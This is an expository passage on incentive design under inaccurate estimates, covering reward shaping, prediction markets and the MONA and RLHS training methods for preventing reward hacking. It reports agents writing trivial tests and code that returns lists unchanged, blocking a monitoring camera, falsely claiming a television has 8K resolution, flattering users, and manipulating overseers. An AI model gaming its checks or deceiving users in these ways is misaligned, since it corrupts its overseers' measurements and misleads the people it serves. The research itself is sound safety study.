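*The Inefficient Markets Hypothesis* (Hellwig, 2026), a Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago working paper, gives a formal condition. In the paper's model, early shareholders invest capital $k$ at a cost $C(k)$. News $z$ about the company's prospects then arrives, and they either sell to new shareholders or, if nobody will pay anything, close the company. The new shareholders choose how many workers to hire per unit of capital, $\lambda$, and collect the profits.

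Let $R(z,\lambda)$ be the true expected profit per unit of capital and $\hat R(z,\lambda)$ the price per unit. The early shareholders choose $k$ to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max\{0, \hat R(z,\lambda^*)\}\big]\,k - C(k)$$

where $\lambda^*$ is the hiring that suits the new shareholders. Hellwig proves that if $\hat R = R$ for every $z$ and every $\lambda$, the early shareholders never close the company and, as in Albagli and colleagues' simpler model, they invest the amount that maximises its total value.

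A price that is right only on average can still lead shareholders to make bad decisions. Suppose investing $k$ units of capital costs $C(k) = k^2/2$, and good and bad news are equally likely. Each unit earns 12 after good news and 4 after bad, an average of 8. The best investment is therefore 8 units, which creates a value of $64 - 32 = 32$. Now suppose investors overreact, so that the price per unit is 18 after good news and −2 after bad, which still averages 8. The early shareholders can close the company after bad news and receive nothing, so they expect $\tfrac12(18) + \tfrac12(0) = 9$ per unit and invest in 9 units. Half the time they close a company that would have earned 36, and the value created falls to $54 - 40.5 = 13.5$.

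Hellwig also proves a near-converse. Except by numerical coincidence, whenever $\hat R$ differs from $R$, early and later shareholders could both do better by agreeing on a plan in advance. This holds even though everyone in the model is rational and no manager has separate interests.

The share price in Stein's model is accurate only for the amount the manager actually borrows. If the manager borrowed a different amount, investors would not notice and the price would be wrong. A price gives good incentives only if it is also accurate for the actions the agent rejects. This is hard for a critic too, because it learns from the policy's own runs and has little evidence about actions the policy rarely tries.

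Jensen became less confident in market prices over time. In *The Agency Costs of Overvalued Equity* (2004), he complained that hardly anyone in finance had considered what happens inside a company whose share price is too high. *The Lessons of Michael C. Jensen* (2025) describes how he paid more attention to market inefficiencies as his career went on.

### Payments that cancel by the end

One scheme in reinforcement learning protects the agent's incentives however inaccurate the estimate is. Developers often use reward shaping, which adds extra rewards to the real one to guide an agent that would otherwise wait a long time for feedback. Shaping can go badly wrong. In a 1998 experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm, a program learning to ride a simulated bicycle was rewarded for riding towards a goal but not penalised for riding away, so it learned to ride in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around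 its starting point.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, showed how to avoid this. They give every state $s$ a score $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and pay the agent for the change in potential at each step:

$$F(s_t, s_{t+1}) = \gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$$

Klassen's (2016) lecture slides on this paper describe a small track on which each move gives a reward of −1 and reaching the goal gives 100. If a move towards the goal earns a bonus of 3 and a move away has no added penalty, going forward and back earns $2 - 1 = 1$, so the agent does best by never reaching the goal. If the bonus is instead the change in a potential that rises by 3 with each forward move, moving back has an added penalty of 3, and the same loop earns −2.

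The proof takes one line. Over an episode of $T$ steps, the discounted payments add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

because the potential of each state along the way is added when the agent arrives there and subtracted when it leaves. Suppose the potential is zero wherever an episode can end. The total is then $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on where the agent started. Shaping changes the return of every policy by the same amount, so it cannot change which policy is best, or the order of the others.

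*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that, when there is discounting, every step around a loop can still earn a positive shaping reward. The theorem shows only that no policy can raise its total by looping. Ng and colleagues also proved that the potential form is necessary if the designer knows nothing about the environment. Any other reward added for moving between states, apart from a rescaling of the original reward, will make a worse policy look best in some environment.

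In the example from the first section, project A's true value and estimate are both 5, while project B has a true value of 2 and an estimate of 8. Suppose there is no discounting, and the potential is zero before the choice, equal to the chosen project's estimate after it, and zero again after the outcome.

| | On approval | Outcome | Potential returns to zero | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Project A** | +5 | +5 | −5 | 5 |
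| **Project B** | +8 | +2 | −8 | 2 |

An agent that picks B gains 8 at once and loses 6 at the end. Its total is 2, the true value, and would still be 2 if the estimate had been 800.

### Who is still there when the bill arrives

If the potential is a critic's prediction, the real reward plus the shaping term is $r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$, which is the one-step error that training with $\lambda = 0$ uses to judge each action. With $\lambda = 0$, the algorithm credits the choice of B with the gain of 8 and assigns the loss of 6 to whatever the agent does later. Shaping with full returns assigns both to the choice of B. The gain and loss are the same in both cases, so shaping protects only because full returns count both toward the action that caused them.

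An accurate price or critic can fail to keep an impatient agent honest. Suppose the agent values a payment at the end at a fraction $d$ of the same payment now, while the designer assumes no discounting. A is worth $5$ to this agent and B is worth $8 - 6d$, so the agent prefers B whenever $d$ is below one half. A manager who expects to leave before the outcome has a $d$ close to zero.

Stopping early does the same damage to a patient agent. If an episode ends after approval and before the outcome, A has earned 5 and B has earned 8, so B wins. *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2024) gives the return after a cut at step $H$ as

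$$R' = R + \gamma^H\Phi(s_H) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The middle term depends on the state the agent has reached, so it rewards the agent for being in a high-potential state when time runs out. If a fraction $q$ of episodes stop before the outcome, B earns $8q + 2(1-q) = 2 + 6q$ on average and A earns 5, so B earns more than A when $q > 1/2$.

The usual remedy, which Grześ proposed in 2017, sets the potential to zero at the last state of every episode, including those that stop early. Then both projects earn nothing in a truncated episode, and A stays ahead as long as some episodes run to the end. But the truncated episodes contain no information about which project is better. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) therefore leaves the final potential in place to speed up learning. It accepts that this may change the best policy and relies on the rest of its procedure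 to recover the right one.

So shaping does not remove the need to wait for outcomes. Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that an agent with shaping rewards learns in the same way as an agent without them that uses the potential as its initial value estimates. An accurate potential saves time, but an inaccurate one slows learning until experience corrects the estimates, and that correction requires outcomes.

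*Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses shaping in this supporting role. A language model breaks a robot's task into stages and writes a program that measures progress through them, and this measure serves as the potential. The robot also gets a bonus when it completes the task in simulation. On two difficult tasks, including lifting a peg upright, the method succeeded nearly every time, while the comparison methods stayed below 15 per cent. If the program measures progress wrongly, the bonus still defines success, provided the episodes end in a way that makes the progress rewards cancel.

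### A potential that changes during training

The cancellation requires the designer to subtract the same number that was added. A learned critic keeps changing, so the two numbers can differ. Suppose the critic rates B at 8 when the agent approves it, then lowers the rating to 3 as it becomes more accurate. If the algorithm uses the new rating to calculate the final reward, it subtracts only 3. The agent's total for B is then $8 + 2 - 3 = 7$, more than the 5 it would get for A, so correcting the critic has made the agent better off for inflating B's rating.

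In general, when the algorithm calculates each payment with the critic's current version $\Phi_t$, the sum contains an extra term,

$$\sum_{t \ge 1} \gamma^t\big[\Phi_{t-1}(s_t) - \Phi_t(s_t)\big]$$

which is positive when the critic marks down states the agent has already been paid for reaching. There are two simple ways to prevent this. The designer can keep the critic fixed within each episode and update it only between episodes, or can charge the agent for the revision by paying $\gamma\Phi_{t+1}(s_{t+1}) - \Phi_t(s_t)$. With the second formula, the drop from 8 to 3 costs the agent 5, the last step costs 3, and the total for B is again 2.

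More elaborate potentials need more care. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) reviews attempts to make the potential depend on the agent's action as well as the state. The potential can then raise an action's score, and the designer has to remove it from the agent's learned values before using them to choose actions. In 2015 Harutyunyan and colleagues published a method for turning any reward function into a potential that changes during learning. Behboudian and colleagues showed in 2022 that this method can change which policy is best. They proposed shrinking the shaping rewards gradually to zero by the end of training.

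### Estimators who lose money when they are wrong

A critic that overrates B loses nothing by it, though its developers may retrain it. In the 1980s the computer scientist John Holland designed a learning system in which the estimators did have something to lose. The system consists of many simple rules that compete to act. Each rule has a store of credit and bids part of it for a turn. The winner gives its bid to the rules that acted just before it and made its turn possible. When the system earns a reward from outside, the rules active at that moment receive it. Holland called the method the bucket brigade because credit passes backwards from rule to rule, like buckets along a line of people at a fire.

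Eric Baum's Hayek machine, from the 1990s, made ownership stricter. Small programs bid for control of the whole task. The highest bidder pays the current owner, acts, keeps any reward that arrives, and sells control at the next auction. Only rewards from outside change the total amount of money, and programs that lose their money disappear. Baum and Durdanovic (2000) reported in *Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy* that such an economy, starting from random code, learned to solve almost all of a set of block-stacking problems with stacks 200 blocks high. The competing methods they tried managed stacks of at most eight.

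An owner's profit is the reward it receives plus the next owner's bid, minus its own bid. This is the critic's one-step error with bids in place of predictions. Suppose a program pays 4 for the right to choose between A and B, and the next bidders offer 5 for a company that has approved A and 8 for one that has approved B. The program picks B and makes a profit of 4. The buyer of B then receives an outcome of 2 and loses 6. After enough losses, these buyers are gone, and those that remain offer only 2 for B. The program would now lose 2 by choosing B and make 1 by choosing A.

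The seller in this example has no reason to care about the final outcome, but comes to act as if it did because the buyers care. But bankruptcy removes only buyers who pay too much on average. If buyers can't tell A from B when they bid, they will learn what an approved project is usually worth and pay that. A seller who finds B slightly cheaper to carry out will then choose it every time, the price will settle at 2, and no buyer will go bankrupt. Stein's investors also lose no money, so they have nothing to correct.

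### Prediction markets and the decisions they inform

A prediction market sells contracts that pay out if some event happens, so the price serves as a forecast of its probability. Anyone who thinks the forecast is too high can profit by selling. The economist Robin Hanson proposed a design in which traders take turns changing the forecast, and each earns the amount by which their change reduced its error. If traders are scored on squared error and the true probability is $p$, someone who moves the forecast from $p + x$ to $p$ can expect to earn $x^2$. When the payments are added up, the intermediate errors cancel, as in shaping, so the sponsor pays only for the improvement from the first forecast to the last.

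A prediction market could supply an agent's reward before the outcome is known. Only the traders would have to wait, since they are paid once the event happens or fails to happen. This works as long as the forecast doesn't affect what anyone does. If a company uses the prices to choose its projects, traders have a reason to influence the choice.

Suppose a company is choosing between projects A and B, each of which would either succeed or fail. It opens a market on each, promises to carry out the one with the higher forecast, and cancels all trades on the other because nobody will find out how it would have gone. The forecast for A is correct at 80 per cent. The forecast for B is 50 per cent, but one trader knows the true chance is 70 per cent. If the trader honestly raises B to 70 per cent, the company still picks A, cancels the trade and pays nothing. If the trader raises B to 81 per cent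 instead, the company picks B. This forecast has an expected squared error of 0.222, down from 0.25, so the trader earns 0.028 on average, and the company carries out a project with a 70 per cent chance of success instead of one with an 80 per cent chance.

Othman and Sandholm (2010), in *Decision Rules and Decision Markets*, proved that, in general, when the decision-maker always takes the option with the highest forecast, a trader can gain by exaggerating the chances of a worse one. The trader in the example exaggerates because it knows something about B and can profit from that knowledge only if the company chooses B, not because it prefers B.

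*Decision Markets with Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2011) describes a way to avoid this problem. The decision-maker gives every option some chance of being chosen, and divides the payment on the chosen option by the chance it had. Suppose the company chooses the favourite nine times in ten and the other project one time in ten. If the trader is honest, B has a one in ten chance of being chosen and the trader earns ten times the usual amount when it is, so the expected payment is the full improvement of 0.04. A trader who exaggerates still expects only 0.028. Because the chance of selection cancels out of the expected payment, the trader no longer has a reason to influence the decision.

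But the company must actually carry out the project it believes is worse one time in ten. It can do this less often, but the payments then get larger, so few traders could afford to be honest about an option that the company almost never takes. If the company carries out B and B fails, the honest trader owes 2.4 if the chance of choosing B was one in ten, and 24 if it was one in a hundred.

Rubi Hudson, in comments on an AI safety forum, suggests another solution, which is to make forecasters compete. Each forecaster's reward is its own score minus a rival's. Suppose two forecasters both know that B's true chance is 70 per cent. If one announces 81 per cent to get B chosen and the other reports honestly, the first expects to score $0.11^2 = 0.012$ less than its rival. If both report honestly, each gets a reward of zero. Hudson adds that once this method provides honest forecasts, it is unclear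 why anyone would also need a market.

### When the agent can trade or control the information

So far the traders have only forecast what somebody else will do. Suppose a manager's bonus depends on the forecast that their own project will succeed, and the manager can trade. Let the bonus be worth $m$ for each unit of forecast and let the market pay $s$ times the improvement in squared error. Pushing the forecast up by $x$ above the truth brings in $mx$ and costs $sx^2$ on average, so the manager pushes it up by

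$$x = \frac{m}{2s}$$

With $m = 10$ and $s = 50$, the inflation is ten percentage points. Larger stakes reduce it but don't eliminate it. Other traders can eliminate it if they know the correct forecast and trade before the company calculates the bonus. They can expect to earn $sx^2$ by moving the forecast back.

An agent that can both trade and act may also find it easier to change the outcome than to predict it. If a project has a 70 per cent chance of success, even the best forecast has an expected squared error of 0.21. A manager who predicts certain failure and then sabotages the project has an error of zero. Hudson argues that scoring forecasters against one another removes this incentive too, since a more predictable world helps all of them equally and the gains cancel. That holds when the rivals know about the sabotage, but a manager who keeps it secret will outscore them.

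The manager may also supply most of what the traders know. A market has an advantage over a fixed critic here, because it pays people to look for what the manager has left out. A trader who visits the factory and finds the worn machinery can sell before anyone else does. But this only helps if traders can find what was left out. Outside traders cannot see the borrowing in Stein's model, so paying them to look for it would change nothing.

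## The view that predictions are safer to reward than outcomes

An agent that acts over many steps may be able to interfere with how its outcomes are measured. This is a problem for the arguments so far, in which the realised outcome is the standard that a prediction ought to match. Suppose an AI system writes software and also writes the tests that decide whether the software works. If its developers reward it for passing the tests, it can earn the reward by writing easy tests. Waiting for the test results doesn't help, because the agent has already made the tests unreliable.

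In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose rewarding a prediction instead of an outcome. Their method, developed at Google DeepMind, is called "myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval". After each step, an overseer judges how useful that step looks for the rest of the task, without seeing what it leads to. The agent gets no credit for anything that happens later, so it gains nothing from a step that only serves to corrupt a later measurement, unless the overseer judges that step useful.

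In Stein's model, the manager's myopia causes the damage. MONA deliberately makes the agent myopic and relies on the overseer to consider long-term effects.

### Approval-directed agents

The idea goes back to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who proposed "approval-directed agents" in 2014. A goal-directed agent looks for the action with the best consequences by some measure. Christiano's agent instead estimates how highly a human overseer would rate each action after thinking about it at length, and takes the one with the highest expected rating. In chess, it would play the move it expects the overseer to rate highest, even if a better one exists.

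This limits the agent's performance, since it acts only on plans that look good to both itself and the overseer. Christiano expected the limit to make mistakes milder. If the overseer is careless, the agent should do careless work, which is easier to notice and correct than the behaviour of an agent given a slightly wrong goal, which may pursue that goal relentlessly and hide the problem.

MONA turns this proposal into a training method. Christiano's agent consults a prediction of the overseer's rating when it acts. MONA instead uses the rating as a reward during training, and the finished policy acts without consulting anyone.

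### Hacks that take one step and hacks that take several

Reward hacking means earning a high reward in a way the designer would not want if they understood it. In a single-step hack, one undesired action earns the high reward, as when a chatbot flatters a user to get a better rating. In a multi-step hack, the agent follows an undesired strategy whose high return requires at least two steps, none of which is enough by itself. For example, a coding agent might write easy tests and then write bad code that exploits them. The easy tests would earn little without that code, and the code would fail proper tests.

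MONA addresses only reward hacks that take multiple steps. A step ends when the agent receives a reward or a response from its environment, so a whole reply in a conversation can count as one step. Farquhar and colleagues expect multi-step hacks to be harder to detect because early steps can weaken the checks on later ones. A long series of steps can also lead to situations no human has seen before, where an overseer has little to rely on except the measured reward.

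### The objective

An ordinary agent learns to choose the action with the highest expected return. With MONA, the agent instead learns to maximise

$$r^I(s_t, a_t) + r^A(s_t, a_t)$$

where $r^I$ is the instantaneous reward, often zero in the middle of a task, and $r^A$ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. In the policy-gradient formula from the first section, this sum replaces the return. The code cuts each recorded run into episodes of a single step, adds the approval and then applies the usual update.

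MONA resembles training with $\lambda = 0$, where the critic's prediction for the next state stands in for all later rewards. But the critic learns from the rewards the policy later collects. If an agent disables a sensor and then earns a high reward, the critic learns to assign a high value to states with a disabled sensor, which teaches the agent to disable it. MONA requires an approval signal that is not trained on the consequences of the agent's actions.

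Giving feedback on every step is therefore not enough. Many researchers use the term "process supervision" for training that scores individual steps but still optimises the sum of the scores. An agent trained this way can take a step that scores slightly lower if it makes a later hack easier.

### Which variables the agent has a reason to control

Farquhar and colleagues draw each training method as a causal diagram, with arrows from each variable to the variables it affects. An agent has a "control incentive" on a variable if it could get more reward by setting that variable directly. This incentive can exist only if a path of arrows runs from the agent's action, through the variable, to a reward that counts towards that action.

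An ordinary agent's action affects the next state and, through it, every later state in the episode. The reward from each of these states counts towards the action, so the agent has a control incentive on all of the later states and rewards. A MONA agent's action also affects the distant future, but no reward from that future counts towards the action. According to the theorem, a MONA agent has a control incentive only on the next state, the instantaneous reward and the approval.

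The approval is on that list, and Farquhar and colleagues concede that the agent still has an incentive to manipulate the source of the approval, for example by making a human rater think that an action will turn out well. MONA removes the incentive to spend one step preparing to inflate a later estimate or corrupt a later measurement, but it does not stop an agent from inflating the current estimate.

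The theorem also concerns only what training rewards. A model might still pursue goals over many steps if it acquired them in some other part of its training. An agent might also happen to carry out the first half of a hack because that half looks useful on its own. Farquhar and colleagues think this is much less dangerous than training that searches for such hacks, but they could not prove that short-sighted training rules them out.

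### Keeping the remaining hacks small

*David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval* (Filan, 2025), an interview with a researcher who worked on MONA, gives two reasons for accepting this trade. An agent has fewer ways to trick its overseer in one step than in ten, and it starts each step from a situation the overseer still understands. Lindner also said that reinforcement learning from human feedback is already close to MONA, since people usually rate one response at a time. Chatbots trained that way flatter their users, which is the kind of hack MONA does not prevent.

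How much MONA protects therefore depends on the length of each step. Developers might stop a research agent after an hour and ask whether its approach is sensible, instead of letting it work for a day and judging the result. Lindner advised choosing the longest step in which the model could not cause a catastrophe or set up a plan that people could not undo. That step might be short for a very capable agent, but nobody knows how short it would need to be.

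### When a better forecast makes things worse

In the previous section, a more accurate price or critic gave the agent better incentives. With MONA, the benefit of more accurate forecasts depends on what the overseer is forecasting.

Suppose honest work earns a measured reward of 5 and is worth 5. The agent could instead use its first step to disable a sensor, and later collect a measured reward of 8 for work worth 2. Ordinary training favours disabling the sensor. With MONA, an overseer who sees no point in the first step gives it an approval of about 0, so the agent learns to do the honest work. The agent also learns honest work if the overseer understands the plan, because the step then gets an approval of 2 at most. But an overseer who can tell that the step will lead to a measured reward of 8, but not why, gives it 8, and the agent learns to disable the sensor from approval alone.

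Filan pointed out a dangerous middle ground, in which an overseer knows enough to foresee the high reward but not enough to object to how it comes about. In one of his examples, an agent sets up a company, or another computer program, with instructions to raise some number. An overseer may correctly predict that the number will rise without being able to foresee what the company will do to raise it. Lindner thought that a person who imagines a plan step by step would rarely end up in the middle ground, but agreed that a prediction market could. Traders earn money by forecasting the measured result, so those who notice that a plan would raise it by objectionable means still have a reason to bid up the price, which increases the agent's reward.

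Farquhar and colleagues rank several ways to produce approval by how safe they expect each to be:

- The overseer judges whether the step would help if the overseer had to finish the task. This is among the safest methods but also the most restrictive, because the overseer must be capable of completing the plan.
- The overseer judges how useful the step is, assuming that the agent will continue. This allows plans that the overseer could recognise as good but not carry out. They expect this to be the right choice in many cases.
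- The overseer asks a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market or a team of researchers, and then has to worry about whether that predictor shares the overseer's aims.
- The overseer uses simulated or real consequences. At the extreme, this is ordinary reinforcement learning again, and hacking did return when they computed approval from rolled-out outcomes.

A theorem shows that MONA finds an optimal policy if the approval equals the future value that an optimal policy would achieve. "Optimal" here means best according to the reward as written, including its mistakes, so if the reward counts 8 for disabling the sensor, the approval does too.

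### The imagined future can also mislead

The AI researcher Richard Ngo argued in 2020 that an overseer can fall for a result they have only imagined. Filan gave the example of an AI system that writes a book one paragraph at a time. The overseer reads the opening paragraph and imagines how the book will continue. If the overseer foresees that it will become propaganda for AI but likes it anyway, because the propaganda is persuasive or because the book would sell, they approve the opening paragraph and so reward the first step of a long manipulative plan.

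Lindner accepted that a policy like this could earn the highest possible reward under MONA, but he doubted that training would produce it, because training changes the agent gradually and each change must earn more approval than the alternatives. An agent that already planned to manipulate its overseer could exploit the overseer's imagination, but MONA would not normally reward the early changes that lead to such an agent.

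Filan was less sure and invented a case in which small changes would be enough. A system that makes chemicals produces one that leaves people slightly woozy and cheerful. The overseer realises they would rate it highly after trying it, so they rate it highly now. Each slightly stronger version gets a slightly higher rating. Lindner had no general answer, but said the future reward was leaking into the present approval. He thought an overseer would be more suspicious of this prediction than they would be of the chemical's effects once they had taken it.

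### Writing the tests and then the code

The main experiment used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, on short programming problems in Python. The model first wrote ten tests for a problem, then wrote code to pass them. A separate copy of the model scored each test on whether its input was valid and its expected answer correct. Its instructions did not include checking whether the tests covered the whole problem. The reward for the code was the share of the model's own tests that the code passed, minus a small penalty for length.

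Farquhar and colleagues trained the agent on 649 problems and kept 500 for evaluation. Each problem had ten to twenty tests hidden from the agent. Because the model was already good at these problems, they told it to act as a bad programmer and write incorrect solutions, which left room for training to improve it. They ran ordinary reinforcement learning and MONA ten times each, with different random seeds. Both methods used the same rewards for each step, but only ordinary training let the reward for the code influence how the model wrote tests.

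An invented example shows why this matters. The reward for tests counts one tenth as much as the reward for code. Suppose the scorer gives varied tests 0.9 and trivial tests 0.8, and the agent's code passes 70 per cent of the varied tests and all the trivial ones. Ignoring length, the rewards are:

| | Tests | Code | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Varied tests** | 0.09 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| **Trivial tests** | 0.08 | 1.00 | 1.08 |

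Ordinary training favours trivial tests because it compares total rewards. When MONA trains the first step, it compares only the rewards for the tests, so it favours varied ones.

After 300 to 400 training steps, the two kinds of agent had begun to differ. One problem asked for code to capitalise the first and last letters of every word in a text. The ordinary agent tested only single words and an empty text, while the MONA agent also tested whole sentences. By about 500 steps, the ordinary agent was hacking openly. When asked to sort a list of numbers, the MONA agent wrote code that sorted it, but the ordinary agent wrote the same test ten times, using an already sorted list, and then wrote code that returned the list unchanged.

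The ordinary agents finished with higher measured rewards than the MONA agents but did worse on the hidden tests. The MONA agents also tried some multi-step hacks, but their training did not reinforce these hacks.

### How much the scorer helped

Filan asked why MONA agents didn't write trivial tests anyway. A trivial test can be valid and correct, and would get full marks under the scorer's written instructions. In the example above, if the scorer gave both kinds of test 0.9, MONA would favour neither, whereas ordinary training would favour trivial ones. Which kind the model wrote under MONA would then depend on what it tended to write before training.

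Lindner replied that the scorer probably had a mild preference for thorough tests despite its instructions. The team had not tried a reward for correctness alone. He thought the scorer was a fair stand-in for a human, who might not spot the hack but would find it odd to see the same test ten times. The experiment supports the claim that cutting off later rewards removes the pressure to hack. It is weaker evidence that approval leads to good tests, because the scorer's unintended preference may partly explain them.

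MONA did not prevent single-step hacks in the same task. Agents sometimes wrote code that listed each test's input and returned the expected answer instead of solving the problem. The length penalty discouraged this by subtracting 0.002 from the reward for each character, so 250 extra characters cancelled half the reward for passing all the tests. It worked because Farquhar and colleagues knew about the hack and could penalise it directly.

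They found a similar pattern in a second language-model task, about loan applications, where ordinary training led to a multi-step hack and MONA did not. They also built an auction game in which they expected ordinary agents to learn to collude. The agents tried collusion but didn't settle on it, so there was no collusion for MONA to prevent. Lindner told Filan that the project had not produced the realistic demonstrations the team wanted, and that nobody would build a coding agent this way. When the work began, language-model agents did too poorly on longer tasks for the team to train them further.

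### A camera that the agent can block

Camera Dropbox is a simple simulated world that allows tests over more steps. The agent moves around a small grid, usually four squares by four. It earns 1 for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 for each move. The episode ends when a camera detects a box entering the hole, so the agent should be able to score only once. But it can block the camera with one box, then push both boxes into the hole.

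The intended reward is 1 for the first box and −1 for the second. If the honest plan takes 10 moves and the hack takes 25, the honest plan earns 0.90 in both measured and intended reward. The hack earns a measured reward of $2 - 0.25 = 1.75$ but an intended reward of $1 - 1 - 0.25 = -0.25$.

Farquhar and colleagues simulated a good overseer by working out the best policy for the intended reward and using that policy's expected future reward as the approval. A MONA agent then learned to push in one box and stop, while an ordinary agent learned to block the camera. They found the same difference when they trained neural networks with a standard policy-gradient method. When they started MONA from a network that always blocked the camera, the network unlearned the hack in about as many steps as a new network needed to learn the intended behaviour, so MONA can remove the hack as well as prevent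 it.

The experiment simulated a worse overseer by adding random noise to the forecasts, with a standard deviation of 0.9 in one version. Noise easily hides the differences between these forecasts, because a move that shortens the honest plan usually raises the forecast by only 0.01 and a move that lengthens it lowers the forecast by 0.01. The agent therefore has to detect a difference of 0.02.

A longer optimisation horizon helped with this. The agent counted the measured rewards for several steps, rather than just the next one, and relied on the overseer's forecast for what came after. With noisier forecasts the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task at all, but if the horizon was too long it learned to block the camera. Even with a lot of noise, some intermediate horizons gave good performance without hacking. Agents with no forecast also needed a longer horizon, though they avoided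 hacking better than agents with very noisy forecasts.

The safe range of horizons depends on how difficult the hack is. When Farquhar and colleagues changed the world so that blocking the camera took two or three boxes instead of one, agents could look further ahead before they learned to block it. A developer who doesn't know what hacks exist can't determine the safe horizon this way. Looking further ahead also doesn't always raise the total reward. In one small example, an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 and one that looks two steps ahead earns −91.

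### Replacing the ideal overseer with a learned one

The clean result in Camera Dropbox relied on approval computed from the intended reward, which a developer would not have for a real task. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, replaced this approval with a learned one. One simple classifier estimated the probability that a move belonged to the intended behaviour, and another estimated the probability that it belonged to the hack. The approval was the first probability minus the second.

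| | Reward hacking | Intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary training** | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| **MONA with ideal approval** | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| **MONA with the best learned approver** | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The figures for ordinary training and ideal approval come from data that Farquhar and colleagues had released, so they confirm the original findings but are not a replication. Only the learned approver involved new training, and its result of zero is weak evidence of safety because the agent trained so briefly. It trained for 1,536 steps, enough for about 30 episodes of the full 50 steps, compared with about a million steps in the original experiment. Its average true return was −0.363, close to the −0.5 it would have earned by wandering until time ran out.

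Heath points out that an agent that can hardly push a box into a hole is unlikely to manage the longer plan of blocking the camera first, and that most of the configurations had only one run. With more training, the agent might learn the task or it might start to hack. One of the learned approver's classifiers also learned from examples of the hack, which an overseer facing an unknown hack would not have.

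### What the overseer cannot foresee

MONA keeps agents from learning plans that the overseer doesn't understand, whether those plans are harmful or excellent. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played in its second game against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The move baffled top players, who at first thought it might be a blunder, but it turned out to be brilliant. The researchers think such a move would be difficult or impossible to learn with MONA, because a human overseer could not have predicted how good it was.

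In Go this would be pure loss, since the rules define winning exactly. When the reward may be wrong, a strange plan with a high score could be a discovery or a hack, and the overseer may be unable to tell which. Training with MONA avoids the hacks but also loses the discoveries. The manager in Brandenburger and Polak's model similarly follows investors' opinion over a better private report, but in that case nobody gains.

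An agent can still do better than its overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval correctly measures how well an expert would do from each position, an agent that fully optimises that approval will earn at least as much measured reward as the expert. The agent can compare every available move by the expert's standards, including the best one, which the expert may overlook. Lindner said he often recognises a student's research proposal as excellent when he would never have thought of it himself. For the same reason, he expected MONA to produce research assistants better than their overseers.

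Filan, who follows computer Go closely, doubted that Move 37 was beyond human approval. Commentators found it unusual but didn't dismiss it, and Lee thought about it for a long time. Filan suggested measuring the loss in performance directly by training a Go program on a strong amateur's judgement and seeing how far it surpassed that amateur. Lindner liked the idea but had no such result to report.

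In 2025 Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of the time, because developers could still catch most reward hacking and the possible harm was limited. They intended it for agents whose hacks people could no longer detect or undo. Such agents would probably also have the most good ideas that their overseers could not follow.

Filan thought some of the opening moves that Go programs discovered were a better example of the drawback than Move 37. They look bad until a human plays out about ten more moves and sees the point. An overseer who looked that far ahead could approve of them. This is safe in Go, because a position that leads to a win is good however it came about. In other tasks, an overseer who looks further ahead can recognise more good plans, but is also more likely to foresee that a plan will earn a high reward without seeing what is wrong with the plan.

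## The view that feedback should wait for outcomes, real or simulated

MONA does not stop a chatbot from flattering its users, because flattery takes only one step and users reward it immediately. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) start from hacks of this kind and argue that people rate assistants too early. A customer who has just talked to a shopping assistant does not yet know whether its advice was good, so the customer's rating is a forecast shaped by the assistant's own words. The paper's method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), simulates what happens after the advice and shows the judge the result before asking for a rating.

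### Buying an 8K television

In one test conversation, a customer insists on 8K resolution and wants the cheapest television that has it. The assistant can see the features of three televisions, but the customer has to ask about them.

| | Price | Resolution |
|---|---|---|
| **Option A** | $1,860 | 8K |
| **Option B** | $1,010 | Not specified |
| **Option C** | $1,438 | 8K |

An assistant trained on immediate ratings claimed that B had 8K resolution and recommended it as the cheapest choice. The customer, played by another language model, bought it. An assistant trained with RLHS recommended C, which the customer bought. In a similar conversation where no television had 8K resolution, the assistant trained on immediate ratings said that two did, while the RLHS assistant said that none did.

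The customer who buys B leaves the conversation expecting an 8K television for $428 less than C costs. A rating given at that moment rewards the false claim. Lang and colleagues' judge was misled because it could not see everything the agent had done, but this customer has seen the whole conversation, so a fuller transcript would not help.

A similar problem led OpenAI to withdraw a ChatGPT update in April 2025, after it made the chatbot too flattering. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed its focus on short-term feedback and promised to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

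### Foresight value and hindsight value

Let $s$ be the state of the world, including which televisions have 8K resolution, and let $z$ be the customer's state of mind after the conversation. $EU(s,z)$ is the utility the customer can expect if the world is in state $s$ and they act on what they now think. Liang and colleagues define the foresight value, here without their symbols for time and the customer's preferences, as

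$$\overrightarrow{V}(z) = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim b^H(\cdot\mid z)}\big[EU(s,z)\big]$$

where $b^H$ is the customer's belief about the world. The hindsight value is

$$\overleftarrow{V}(z) = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim P^W(\cdot\mid z^W)}\big[EU(s,z)\big]$$

where $P^W$ is the simulator's belief and $z^W$ is the information the simulator has. The formulas differ only in whose belief about the world they use. The assistant can change the customer's belief by talking. It cannot change the simulator's belief if the developers keep the conversation out of the information that the simulator uses to predict the world.

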